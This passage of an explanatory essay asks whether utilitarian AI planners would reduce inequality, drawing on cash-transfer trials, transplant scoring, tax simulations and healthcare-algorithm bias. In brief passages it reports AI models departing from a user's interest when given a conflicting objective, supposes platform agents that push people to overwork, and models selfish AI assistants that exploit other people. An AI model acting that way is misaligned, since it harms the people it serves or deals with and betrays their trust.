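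Galanis and Veneziani consider two options for a planner when past injustice has shaped people's preferences. The planner could replace actual preferences with the ones people would have had without the injustice, but would then have to decide what those are. Or the planner could give more weight to people who used to consume less, which means giving up the equal weights of classical utilitarianism.

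### Do the poorest gain most from cash?

If poor people generally gained more than others from the same amount of money, that would strengthen Hendrycks's argument. A large trial in rural western Kenya tested this. The charity GiveDirectly gave households with thatched roofs about $1,000 each, or 75 per cent of an average household's yearly spending, in three payments. Researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money.

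*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4,749 of the eligible households. The researchers trained machine-learning models on 16 characteristics recorded before the transfers, including household size, assets and employment. The models predicted how much each household would consume without the transfer and how much the transfer would add. The researchers then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most. They sorted each household using models trained on other households, to avoid overstating the accuracy of the predictions.

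Only 26 per cent of the households in the poorest half were also in the half with the largest gains in consumption. The poorest half consumed 45 per cent less per person than the high-gain half, but the transfer raised consumption by about $405 per household in the high-gain half and $247 in the poorest half, after adjusting for local prices. Gains in assets and income were also larger in the high-gain half, but these differences were smaller, and the difference in assets was within the margin of error. Food security, measured by an index, improved about as much in the poorest half as in the half where it improved most.

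Household size predicted both poverty and gains far better than anything else. Households in the poorest half had about three members, and those in the high-gain half had about six. Dividing the average gains by these sizes gives roughly $83 per person in the poorest half and $67 in the high-gain half. The poorer individuals gained slightly more, so the trial does not show that poor people benefit less from the same amount of money. A system with a fixed number of transfers would still tend to favour larger households, because each transfer to them adds more total consumption.

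To see which households a planner should choose, the researchers applied different values of η to consumption per person and let the planner give transfers to half the sample. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because some households belong to both groups.

| η | Chosen households in the poorest half | Chosen households in the high-gain half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 87% |
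| 1 | 43% | 78% |
| 2 | 53% | 68% |
| 4 | 64% | 59% |

With η between 1 and 2, where most estimates lie, about half of the transfers go to households outside the poorest half. These percentages are approximate because the researchers raised everyone's predicted consumption by the same amount, making the lowest $200 per person. They did this because the models predicted negative consumption for a few households, and the calculation doesn't work for negative values. The increase changes the ratio of the poorest households' consumption to everyone else's, and the effect of η depends on that ratio.

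In the published article of the same name, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". They also tested a different family of curves, and with the most strongly curved one, 96 per cent of the chosen households came from the poorest half. That curve implies that a person would accept a guaranteed $33 instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing. Few people are that cautious about such small amounts, so a planner would need a reason beyond ordinary diminishing returns to choose this way, such as giving extra weight to gains for the worse off.

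Some of the households that gained less were headed by widows or had few adults of working age. In the working paper, Haushofer and colleagues also warn that members of marginalised groups may gain less from help because they lack other people's advantages, and that sending money to those who use it most "effectively" would then reinforce the inequality. They suggest that such groups may need larger or longer-lasting support, or a different kind of help. On this view, a government could partly change a low conversion rate for a single payment of $1,000.

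### Evidence from other programmes

In other programmes, it is not clear-cut whether the worst off gain most. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) reanalysed five randomised trials of grants for very poor families in India, job training in the US, smaller classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. For each trial, they predicted how badly people would do without help and checked whether those predicted to do worst gained most.

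In most of the five trials, people with worse prospects tended to gain more, but in the job-training trial there was almost no relationship. The estimates were so uncertain, though, that there was very little statistically significant evidence for the pattern in any of the trials. People with equally bad prospects also differed widely in how much they gained, so a system with good predictions would have plenty of reasons to treat them differently.

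The available data mostly didn't allow such predictions. When Sharma and Wilder gave the help to people with the highest predicted gains, only the Tennessee trial showed a clear advantage over helping those with the worst prospects. They then simulated a much better predictor by letting it see part of each person's outcome in advance. Choosing by gains now produced a higher total in all five trials. In most cases where it won, a planner would have had to value gains for a person with bad prospects at least 4.5 times as much as gains for a person with good prospects to prefer the other method. (Here "bad" and "good" mean the 75th and 25th percentiles of risk.)

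The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit, since a predictor given the outcomes will also pick people who did well by luck. It still supports the worry about Lerner's argument. With the data most programmes have, helping the people with the worst prospects often raises the total about as much as choosing people by their predicted gains. As prediction improves, the two methods will choose increasingly different people.

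Evidence from Morocco is less favourable to the poor than evidence from most of these trials. The Tayssir programme paid families with school-age children. One version only labelled the money as support for education, while three others made it conditional on attendance. The trial had 5,409 households in these four groups and 735 in a control group. Rehill and Biddle (2024), in *Heterogeneous treatment effect estimation with high-dimensional data in public policy evaluation*, looked for differences in the programme's effect on maths scores across 1,936 characteristics recorded before it began.

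Children from more disadvantaged backgrounds gained less from the payments, and attaching conditions to the payments hurt them more. Earlier research on such programmes suggests that one reason conditions hurt them more may be that the poorest families depend on their children's work, and so lose the money when they can't meet the attendance rule. But a maths test measures only part of what a payment does for a family. Parents who spent the money on food or debts may have gained a good deal without any change in their child's score.

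The choice of outcome can even reverse the ranking. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) estimated how PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico, affected consumption, child health and school attendance. A policymaker who cared only about schooling should have given priority to richer households, while one who cared only about health should have favoured indigenous households. So whether poor people appear to have high or low conversion rates can depend on which outcomes a system's designers count as wellbeing.

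PROGRESA also shows that a system can send more help to a group without valuing that group's wellbeing more. Indigenous households were more likely than others to qualify for the programme. But according to Björkegren and colleagues, they gained so much more from it that the actual ranking was consistent with counting their gains about 12 per cent less than other households' gains. If everyone's gains had counted equally, Indigenous households would have had even higher priority.

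Better predictions of who gains most also cost money that could pay for more help. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for comparing the two uses. In its simplified model of a programme that tries to reach the people in greatest need, adding places does far more good than improving the predictions when there are places for only a small share of the population. Anyone worried about inequality has another reason to favour expanding a programme, because fewer people with low predicted gains miss out.

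### Help that only one person can receive

Emil still gets 30 of the 90 units because the planner can divide them. Nobody can divide a donated organ or a place in a housing programme this way, so diminishing returns can't spread the benefit. If one patient would gain 3.1 years from a transplant and another 3.0, a system that maximises the total always chooses the first. Tossing a coin would give both patients the same chance and lower the average gain by only 0.05 years, but having a chance adds nothing to the total. If the same characteristics lower a person's predicted gain in one decision after another, that person may lose every time.

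The utilitarian reply to Sen is also weaker when the resource is life-saving treatment. A disabled person may gain more than anyone else from extra money, but the gain from saving their life is all the wellbeing they would have during the rest of it. If the disability lowers that wellbeing, a utilitarian system has less reason to save them than to save someone without a disability. A system could avoid this by giving every year of life the same value, but it would then be maximising years of life instead of total wellbeing.

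The Transplant Benefit Score, which the UK introduced for liver transplants in 2018, counts time in this way. It estimates how long a patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer, and subtracts how long they would live in that time without it. The score takes account of need, since patients who would otherwise die soon have more time to gain. But it lowers the priority of patients so ill that they would probably die even with a transplant.

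Younger patients and some doctors have objected that the score puts the young at a disadvantage. The five-year limit helps explain why. A 30-year-old who would probably live through four of the next five years without a transplant, and all five with one, gains only one year within the limit, even if the transplant would eventually add 30. A 60-year-old who would live for one year without a transplant, and four and a half of the five with one, gains three and a half years within the limit and perhaps 12 in the long run. The 60-year-old therefore gets the liver, even though the 30-year-old would gain more years overall.

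This ranking can be defended because the 60-year-old will probably die soon without the liver, while the 30-year-old may survive until another becomes available. Predictions over five years are also more reliable than predictions over thirty. A longer limit would help younger patients, but past transplant records can hardly support the forecasts it would need. It also isn't obvious which patient is worse off, since the 60-year-old is closer to death but the 30-year-old has lived only half as long.

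Homelessness services face a similar choice. In a 2019 paper, Amanda Kube, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler used records from a US homelessness system to estimate each household's risk of becoming homeless again after each type of service. They then reassigned households to the existing places to minimise the expected number returning to homelessness. The predicted total fell, but some households had a higher risk than under their original service. When the number of places is fixed, moving one household into a more effective service can mean moving another out.

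The household in greater need can lose out when another would benefit more from the same help. Suppose a programme has one place in supported housing and two households that would otherwise go to a shelter. The place would lower the first household's risk of returning to homelessness from 60 to 50 per cent, and the second's from 30 to 10 per cent. A system that minimises total returns to homelessness gives the place to the second household, leaving the first with a 60 per cent risk.

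Many programmes instead give priority to the people at greatest risk, whether or not the service would help them most. Sharma and Wilder note that homelessness services have used vulnerability scores in this way. They also cite Kube and colleagues, who asked decision-makers to choose between more vulnerable households and households that would make better use of intensive help. In the example, a planner who gives the place to the first household must value preventing its return to homelessness at least twice as much as preventing the second household's.

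## How taxes, work and refusal to adopt change the result

Dora and Emil's total stayed at 90 units however the planner divided it. In a real economy, the division affects the total, because people produce what governments redistribute, and they may work less if taxes take more of their pay.

The economist James Mirrlees gave this problem its standard form in 1971. In his model, a worker's income equals their productivity multiplied by how much they work, and the government sees only the income (Zhang, Xu and Chen, *Welfare-Opaque Income*, 2026). Someone who earns $800 a week may work 40 hours at $20 an hour or 20 hours at $40. A planner would like to tax high productivity without discouraging effort, but an income tax falls on both.

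### Two workers and a planner

Suppose Gus produces $20 an hour and Farah $40. Both get the same wellbeing from the same spending and hours:

wellbeing = 1 + ln(weekly spending / $800) − ½ × (weekly hours / 40)²

Each extra hour of work reduces the worker's wellbeing by more than the hour before. In the two tax rows below, Gus and Farah choose their own hours and split the tax revenue equally.

| | Hours (Gus, Farah) | Spending (Gus, Farah) | Wellbeing (Gus, Farah) | Total wellbeing |
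|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 40, 40 | $800, $1,600 | 0.50, 1.19 | 1.69 |
| Flat tax of 20% | 34, 37 | $756, $1,392 | 0.59, 1.13 | 1.72 |
| Flat tax of 50% | 24, 31 | $667, $1,042 | 0.64, 0.97 | 1.61 |
| Planner who sees productivity | 25, 51 | $1,265, $1,265 | 1.26, 0.66 | 1.92 |

A flat tax of about 20 per cent gives the highest total wellbeing of any flat rate, even though Farah and Gus produce a tenth less than they would untaxed. Gus gains from working six hours less, not from spending more. A 50 per cent tax would make him even better off and narrow the gap in spending, but total wellbeing would be lower than with no tax. A system that maximises total wellbeing would therefore set the tax near 20 per cent, leaving Farah spending 84 per cent more than Gus.

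A planner who could see productivity would instead give Gus and Farah the same spending, because they have the same curve, and have Farah work twice as long, because she produces twice as much in an hour. She ends up worse off than Gus, and much worse off than with no redistribution. Mirrlees showed that this result follows from maximising total wellbeing under fairly general conditions. Spending is now equal, but the gap in wellbeing is 0.60 in Gus's favour, only slightly smaller than the original gap of 0.69 in Farah's favour.

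The planner can't do this when productivity is hidden. Gus's 25 hours bring in about $506. Farah could earn that in less than 13 hours, pass for someone like Gus and still receive $1,265 to spend. Her wellbeing would be 1.41 instead of 0.66. A planner that can observe only income has to leave her enough reward for working, which limits how far it can equalise. The 20 per cent tax achieves about a tenth of the fully informed planner's gain in total wellbeing. A tax with several brackets would do better but could not achieve the full gain.

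### The tax rate at the top

For the highest incomes, the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rate on each extra dollar:

rate = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e)

- g is how much an extra dollar is worth to people in the top bracket, as a fraction of what it is worth when the government redistributes it. With logarithmic wellbeing, g is about 0.05 if top earners have 20 times the income of the people who receive the money.
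- a describes how incomes are spread above the point where the top bracket starts. It is the average income in the bracket divided by the difference between that average and the starting point. If a is 1.5, the average is three times the starting point.
- e is the elasticity of income. If people keep 1 per cent more of each extra dollar they earn, their income rises by e per cent.

Raising the rate brings in more tax on every dollar in the bracket, and moving each extra dollar of tax is worth 1 − g. But the government loses the tax on income that high earners stop earning or reporting as a result. At the best rate, the gain and the loss from one more percentage point are equal.

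Suppose g is 0, meaning an extra dollar for top earners counts for nothing, and a is 1.5. The best rate is then 1 / (1 + 1.5 × e), which is 73 per cent if e is 0.25, 57 per cent if e is 0.5 and 40 per cent if e is 1. The value of g matters much less at the top. With e at 0.25, raising g from 0 to 0.1 lowers the rate only from 73 to 71 per cent.

Two systems that agreed about everyone's wellbeing could therefore still recommend very different taxes if they used different estimates of e. In a 2012 review, Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz put the best US estimates between 0.12 and 0.40, which correspond to top rates of 85 and 63 per cent. If high earners respond to a tax by moving income into lightly taxed forms, governments can also reduce e by closing those loopholes. A system that treated today's estimate as fixed would then recommend too little redistribution by its own standard.

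Very high taxes may stop reducing inequality. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (dos Santos, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which taxes can lower the average return that people earn. If this effect is strong enough, the Gini coefficient falls as the tax rate rises, then goes up again. Wasting part of the revenue on administration also lowers average wealth in the model, but doesn't cause this reversal. The reversal therefore depends on how strongly taxes discourage production, which dos Santos assumes rather than measures.

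All these calculations assume that workers choose their own hours. That may become less accurate as people let AI agents choose shifts or jobs for them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the government then faces a second hidden factor, which is how the agent chooses. If an agent working for a platform pushes people to work longer than is good for them, a higher tax has the extra benefit of reducing their hours. If the agent gives them too little work, the same tax does extra harm. The government could see the same incomes and the same responses to tax in both cases.

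Zhang and colleagues also ran 4,500 trials in which five AI models chose among work options for a person. When told to serve only that person, the models picked the option with the highest score for the person in essentially every trial. When given a conflicting objective, one model mostly kept to that option, while others departed from it in different directions. The trials used invented workers and visible scores, so they are weak evidence of how often such departures happen in practice.

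### A tax on height

A planner that can't observe people's productivity may still be able to observe traits that predict it, such as height. Taller people earn more on average, and nobody can become shorter to avoid a tax, so taxing height moves money towards people with lower earning power without discouraging anyone from working. In *The Optimal Taxation of Height* (2010), the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl used data on height and wages to calculate that a tall person earning $50,000 should pay $4,500 more in tax than a short person with the same income.

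They argued that anyone who accepts the standard utilitarian approach should accept this tax, so anyone who finds the tax absurd should doubt the approach. They were not campaigning for the tax.

Height is a weak predictor of earnings. An AI system with detailed personal data could also use school records, parents' occupations and work histories, each of which would bring it closer to the planner who sees productivity directly. When predictors are weak, the tax hurts people who don't fit the pattern, such as a tall cleaner on a low wage. Stronger predictors would reduce these mistakes but give the system more power to do to productive people what the fully informed planner did to Farah.

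Utilitarians can reply that a real system would have to count the resentment and loss of privacy such taxes would cause. People would also change their behaviour to avoid some of them. If good exam results led to higher taxes for life, some pupils would have a reason to do badly. These problems may rule out many such taxes, but they don't apply equally to every trait. Height is easy to measure and very hard to fake. Most people who reject a height tax also do so without first working out whether resentment would outweigh the gain.

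The example shows that in a plain sum, treating people with the same income alike counts only when it raises the total. Someone can accept this and still think that total wellbeing matters a great deal, but add equal treatment as a constraint and accept a lower total. The constraint needs careful wording. A rule against using any personal trait would also abolish disability benefits, which depend on a visible trait because it predicts need and earning power. Designers would need some basis other than total wellbeing for deciding which traits a system may use.

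### The AI Economist

The most developed attempt to have an AI system set taxes includes such a constraint. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI planner to tax a small simulated economy. The planner had data on the agents' money and trades but not their skill, and it had to apply the same tax brackets to everyone.

The economy is a grid on which four or ten AI agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Agents gain wellbeing from coins and lose it from labour. Each simulation lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate between 0 and 100 per cent for each of seven brackets. The revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

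The agents and the planner both learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and repeating those that bring more reward. Training both at once is unstable, because the agents' best actions depend on the taxes, which the planner keeps adjusting in response to what the agents do. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents first without taxes and then with nearly random tax rates. They let the planner start optimising only once the agents had learned to respond to many different taxes.

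One of the planner's objectives, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, weights each agent's wellbeing by the inverse of their income instead of taking a plain sum, so an agent with a tenth of the income counts ten times as much. The agents' curve is almost straight, with η at 0.23, which makes a coin only 1.7 times as valuable to an agent who has a tenth as much. With the weights included, that coin counts about 17 times as much in the objective. A plain sum would give nearly the same ratio at η = 1.23, which is within the range that Layard and colleagues found in happiness surveys. The objective therefore favours the poor to a realistic degree, but mostly because of the weights.

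In a simple economy with one decision per agent, the planner found almost the same taxes as Saez's formula. In the building economy, its score on the weighted objective was 8 per cent higher than the formula's with four agents and 2 per cent higher with ten. On a second objective, equality multiplied by total income, its score was 12 per cent higher with four agents and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. Zheng and colleagues used a strong version of the formula for comparison, trying many values of e and keeping the one that worked best.

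The elasticity that worked best in Saez's formula was about 3, whereas a standard regression on the simulated incomes and taxes gave 0.87. If g were 0 and a were 1.5, these values would imply top rates of 18 and 43 per cent respectively. Much of the mismatch arose because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect other people's incomes, but the simulated agents depended on one another. When the planner raised the rate in the second-highest bracket, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. The price of materials fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who earned far too little to be in that bracket.

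High earners also learned to avoid tax by bunching their income into some years. The planner still raised total welfare, using an unusual schedule with high rates in the middle brackets and low rates on either side. Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation for the schedules it chose, and a government that used such a system would struggle to explain its tax schedules to taxpayers.

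The simulation also confirms that raising equality lowers productivity when people can choose how much to work. In an earlier version of the research, *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner raised equality by 47 per cent compared with an economy without taxes, and productivity fell by 11 per cent. The size of that loss depends on what the agents can do, and they can't emigrate, hide income, retrain or vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's advantage depends on agents not responding in these ways, and on which social welfare function the researchers choose. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to any real economy.

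### Planners that use language models

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained agents with language models. They simulated up to 100 workers, each with a description such as "a 32-year-old entrepreneur" and skills drawn from US census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work, and another copy of the model acted as the planner and set the taxes. The planner's objective was again the sum of workers' wellbeing, with each worker's wellbeing weighted by the inverse of their income.

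In Karten and colleagues' test with seven tax brackets, the planner scored 93 per cent above the current US schedule, while a version of Saez's approach that searched for the best rates scored 114 per cent above it, about 10 per cent higher than the planner. They write in their abstract, however, that the planner improved welfare relative to Saez's solution. The search started from the planner's own schedule, so its result depended partly on the planner. The model was also small, with 8 billion parameters, and a current one might do better.

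Karten and colleagues weight each worker's wellbeing by dividing it by the worker's pre-tax income, which can also distort the score. If a worker's wellbeing is positive, the score rises when that worker earns less, even if their wellbeing stays the same.

In another experiment, the workers voted each year on who should set the taxes. In a group of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept the third about 25 per cent worse off. A planner with a good objective may never get to pursue that objective if the people it would tax can vote it out.

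*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over ten years, with language models playing both the households and the government. The government's goal was to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, and its taxes scored higher on this measure than Saez's formula, the US tax schedule and no taxes. But the economy without taxes was the least productive of the four, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' simulation it was always the most productive. Wang and colleagues measure productivity as average wealth, which may explain part of the difference. Whether a planner learns that redistribution reduces or increases output would therefore depend on which simulation it is in.

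*Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) uses a planner that is not a language model. The planner maximises the product of the logarithm of output and one minus the Gini coefficient. Because of the logarithm, the amount of output it would give up for more equality depends on the unit in which output is measured. Suppose an economy produces $1 trillion and a policy would raise one minus the Gini coefficient from 0.60 to 0.66. The planner would accept a fall in output of up to 47 per cent if it measured output in billions of dollars, and up to 92 per cent if it measured output in dollars.

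Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, let a language model try out tax policies in a simulated economy before choosing one. Simulated output in 2025 was 8.89 per cent higher than when the model chose without the simulator, and 10.29 per cent higher in a version with an epidemic. The model's goal was to raise output, regardless of who received it.

Apart from that output goal, all these planners' objectives include a preference for equality, either as extra weight for low earners or as a separate term. If these planners make a simulated society more equal, that is not evidence that maximising a plain sum of wellbeing would do so.

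### When people choose their own AI

A government can impose taxes, but people can usually choose which AI system to use. An assistant that maximises everyone's wellbeing will sometimes act against its owner, for instance by giving up a bargain that another buyer needs more. In *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020) simulated what happens when such assistants compete with other kinds.

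In the model, 500 individuals meet in pairs to play a game. Both players choose one of four actions, and the two choices determine what each gains or loses. Most of what one player wins comes from the other, but some combinations of actions produce additional gains for both. People act in their own interest but see the payoffs imperfectly, while AI systems work from the exact payoffs. A selfish AI predicts what a person will do and takes the most it can for its owner, while a utilitarian AI picks the action that gives the two players the highest combined payoff. Individuals then tend to copy others who are doing better than they are, switching to the same kind of AI or to none.

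| Population | Average payoff | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 149 | 0.17 |
| Everyone uses utilitarian AI | 378 | 0.08 |
| Free choice, AI costs money | about 152 | 0.88 |
| Free choice, AI costs nothing | about 150 | 0.14 |

If everyone uses utilitarian AI, the average payoff is two and a half times as high and the Gini coefficient is half as large. Diminishing returns play no part in this, because the model adds up payoffs and counts an extra unit the same for everyone. The Gini measures gaps relative to the average, and it falls because the average grows much faster than the gaps. Based on the figures in the table, the typical gap between two individuals rises from about 51 to about 60. The result therefore doesn't support Hendrycks's argument about rich and poor, but it suggests another way that maximising a total could lower measured inequality.

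That outcome doesn't last when people can choose whether to use a utilitarian AI. The AI gives up its owner's payoff whenever someone else would gain more, so its owner does badly against selfish players. Others see this and don't adopt one. Even if everyone else uses a utilitarian AI, a single person without one could do so well that the others abandon theirs.

Fernandes and colleagues first set a price for AI equal to a quarter of the average payoff without it. In the end, 54 per cent of the population had selfish AI and an average payoff of 370, and the other 46 per cent had no AI and an average of −104. The early adopters had taken so much from the others that those left behind could no longer afford the price. The average for the whole population was almost the same as with no AI, so selfish AI had mostly moved payoffs from one group to the other. (With negative payoffs the Gini is hard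 to interpret, but the gap between the groups is plain enough.)

The price of AI affects inequality as much as its selfishness does. When AI was free, everyone adopted some form of it, 89 per cent chose the selfish kind, and the Gini settled at about 0.14, slightly lower than with no AI. Inequality stayed low because selfish AIs can't exploit each other as they exploit people. In this model, subsidising access would therefore remove most of the inequality but leave the average payoff at about 150, far below the 378 that utilitarian AI could achieve.

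Fernandes and colleagues also tried a compromise, an AI that helps its owner as long as the people it meets do no worse on average than they would against another person. When this was the only kind available, about 40 per cent of the population adopted it. The average payoff rose to 170, the Gini was 0.15, and people without AI gained too. Selfish AI would displace it in open competition, so it needs some regulation, but its owners have to give up far less than they would with a utilitarian AI.

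The model leaves out much that could make cooperation easier. People in it have no reputations, can't refuse to deal with someone and never choose an AI because it is good for others. Changing any of these might help utilitarian AI to survive. But the model also assumes that the AI knows exactly what everyone stands to gain, which makes utilitarian AI look better than it would in practice.

### Effects over decades

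A small cut in annual growth can become a large loss of income over a century. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued for this reason that growth should take priority, as Schmidt and Juijn recount in *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (2021). If redistribution cut growth from 2 to 1 per cent a year, average income after 100 years would be 2.7 times today's instead of 7.2 times, and most of the people who lost out would be from future generations.

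Diminishing returns weaken this argument, because future people will be richer and an extra dollar will do less for them. Suppose a reform raises average wellbeing by as much as giving everyone 10 per cent more income would, but lowers annual growth by 0.1 percentage points. On the logarithmic curve, for about 95 years average wellbeing is higher than it would have been without the reform, and after that it is lower. With a constant population, the losses cancel out the gains after about 190 years.

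Whether a system recommends the reform then depends on how much weight it gives to wellbeing in the distant future. Schmidt and Juijn use a discount rate of 5 per cent a year to represent short-term politics. At that rate, wellbeing 50 years from now counts for less than a tenth as much as wellbeing today, and the gains from the reform outweigh the losses by nearly five to one. A system that gives all future wellbeing equal weight rejects the reform if its forecasts show growth continuing for many centuries. A growing population would strengthen the case against the reform.

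Equality may not slow growth. When poor families can't borrow to pay for education, some talented children never get to use their abilities, and everyone loses what they would have produced. More equal countries may also have better political institutions. In a 2014 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Jonathan Ostry, Andrew Berg and Charalambos Tsangarides found that countries with less inequality after taxes tended to grow faster and for longer, and that redistribution seemed to harm growth only in extreme cases. Comparisons between countries can't show that equality caused the growth, but these findings are a reason not to assume that equality slows it much.

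Cowen's argument also depends on growth raising wellbeing. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people in a country were more satisfied with their lives, yet average satisfaction did not seem to rise as the country grew richer. This could be because people compare themselves with others, and growth can't raise everyone's relative income. Other economists have found that satisfaction does rise with national income. Schmidt and Juijn leave this dispute open, but it matters a great deal when a system has to choose between growth and equality. If Easterlin is right, slower growth in a rich country would reduce wellbeing only slightly.

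Schmidt and Juijn conclude that reducing income inequality in rich countries is likely to increase wellbeing in the short term and over the next few centuries. More speculatively, they argue that greater inequality could harm the very long-term future by increasing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects). They don't say how governments should reduce inequality, and they admit this is a serious limitation. A tax that discourages work and a school programme that raises productivity could have opposite effects on growth.

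For a system that doesn't discount the future, even a tiny change in existential risk could outweigh all the other effects of redistribution. Its recommendation would then depend mainly on how inequality affects the risk of extinction, and there is much less evidence about that than about how much an extra dollar helps a poor person.

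## How wellbeing is measured, and whose is measured badly

The calculations so far have used assumed wellbeing figures, such as Ana's 3 or Emil's conversion rate of 1. A real system would have to estimate these figures from people's spending, service use, survey answers and choices. Each source measures some people's wellbeing better than others'.

For a system that maximises a plain sum of wellbeing, only errors in measuring gains matter. If a survey scores everyone in a village two points too low both before and after a clinic opens, the estimated gain is still right. But if the survey records only half of the improvement, the system will undervalue the clinic and may build it somewhere else.

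### Money

Cost-benefit analysis measures a benefit by people's willingness to pay, which is the most they would pay to get it. This depends on how much the benefit would improve their lives and how much money they have. Suppose a medicine would raise two people's wellbeing by the same small amount, and one earns $10,000 a year and the other $100,000. If wellbeing follows the logarithmic curve, each would give up the same share of their income, so if the poorer person would pay $100, the richer one would pay $1,000. A system that gives the medicine to whoever would pay most will choose the richer person unless the poorer one would gain about ten times as much.

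Adding up surplus has the same problem. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20 for a book and a seller who would accept $10. At a price of $15, each gains $5, and the social surplus is $10. If the seller has an AI system that can predict the most each customer would pay, it can charge this buyer $20, a practice economists call perfect price discrimination. The seller then gains $10 and the buyer nothing, but the social surplus is still $10. If the seller has ten times the buyer's income, the extra $5 is worth ten times as much to the buyer as to the seller, again on the logarithmic curve. A system that maximises social surplus would rank the two prices equally.

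In the clinic example, the pay of the five doctors and the pay of the twenty support staff each count as a $5 million benefit. Most of these people would presumably have other jobs if the clinic didn't exist, so their real gain is smaller. If everyone's next best job paid 10 per cent less, the clinic would raise each group's earnings by $500,000 over ten years, and cost-benefit analysis would still treat the groups equally. But on the logarithmic curve, a tenth of their pay matters as much to a support worker as to a doctor, so the twenty support staff would gain four times as much wellbeing in total as the five doctors.

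Distributional weights can correct much of this, because governments often know people's incomes, but they can't correct for benefits that never had a price. In an example from Hendrycks's textbook, an AI system that offers free lessons to millions of people adds almost nothing to gross domestic product, whereas one that speeds up financial trading could add a lot while doing little for anyone's wellbeing. Gross domestic product also leaves out unpaid work, so if a policy took away the only free afternoon of someone who looks after a disabled parent, the national accounts would show no loss.

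### Health spending as a measure of need

Health systems in the US use algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, these algorithms are applied to about 200 million people a year. The health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. One widely used algorithm estimated need by predicting how much each patient's medical care would cost the following year.

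In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the scores this algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score. In a simulation that removed this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

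The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, average spending was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The bias came from using spending as a measure of need. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients, but spending on them was only 12 per cent higher. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower.

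Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, that Black patients may have less trust in the health system, and that some doctors may treat them differently. Black patients had fewer specialist visits and hospital operations but more emergency visits and dialysis.

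The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients that each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all spending | Their share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
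| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three algorithms found patients with high spending and many illnesses, so a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the share of the highest-risk patients who were Black almost doubled from the first algorithm to the last.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2 per cent if it had chosen the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions.

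The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced predicted spending with an index combining predicted spending and predicted health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Counting chronic conditions is a better measure of need than spending, but it may have a weaker form of the same bias. A condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits. The true gap in illness could therefore be larger than the measured one. Illness is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since the sickest patients don't always gain most from extra care.

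### Later work on proxies for need

An average can hide this kind of error. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the hospital algorithm's score into a prediction of chronic illness, using synthetic records based on the original ones. They detected no error on average, but when they grouped patients by the characteristics that predict illness, the score was too low for the sickest third of the records and too high for the rest. Black patients were overrepresented in that third, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it. Raising the scores of all very sick patients would reduce the overall shortfall but could leave that gap.

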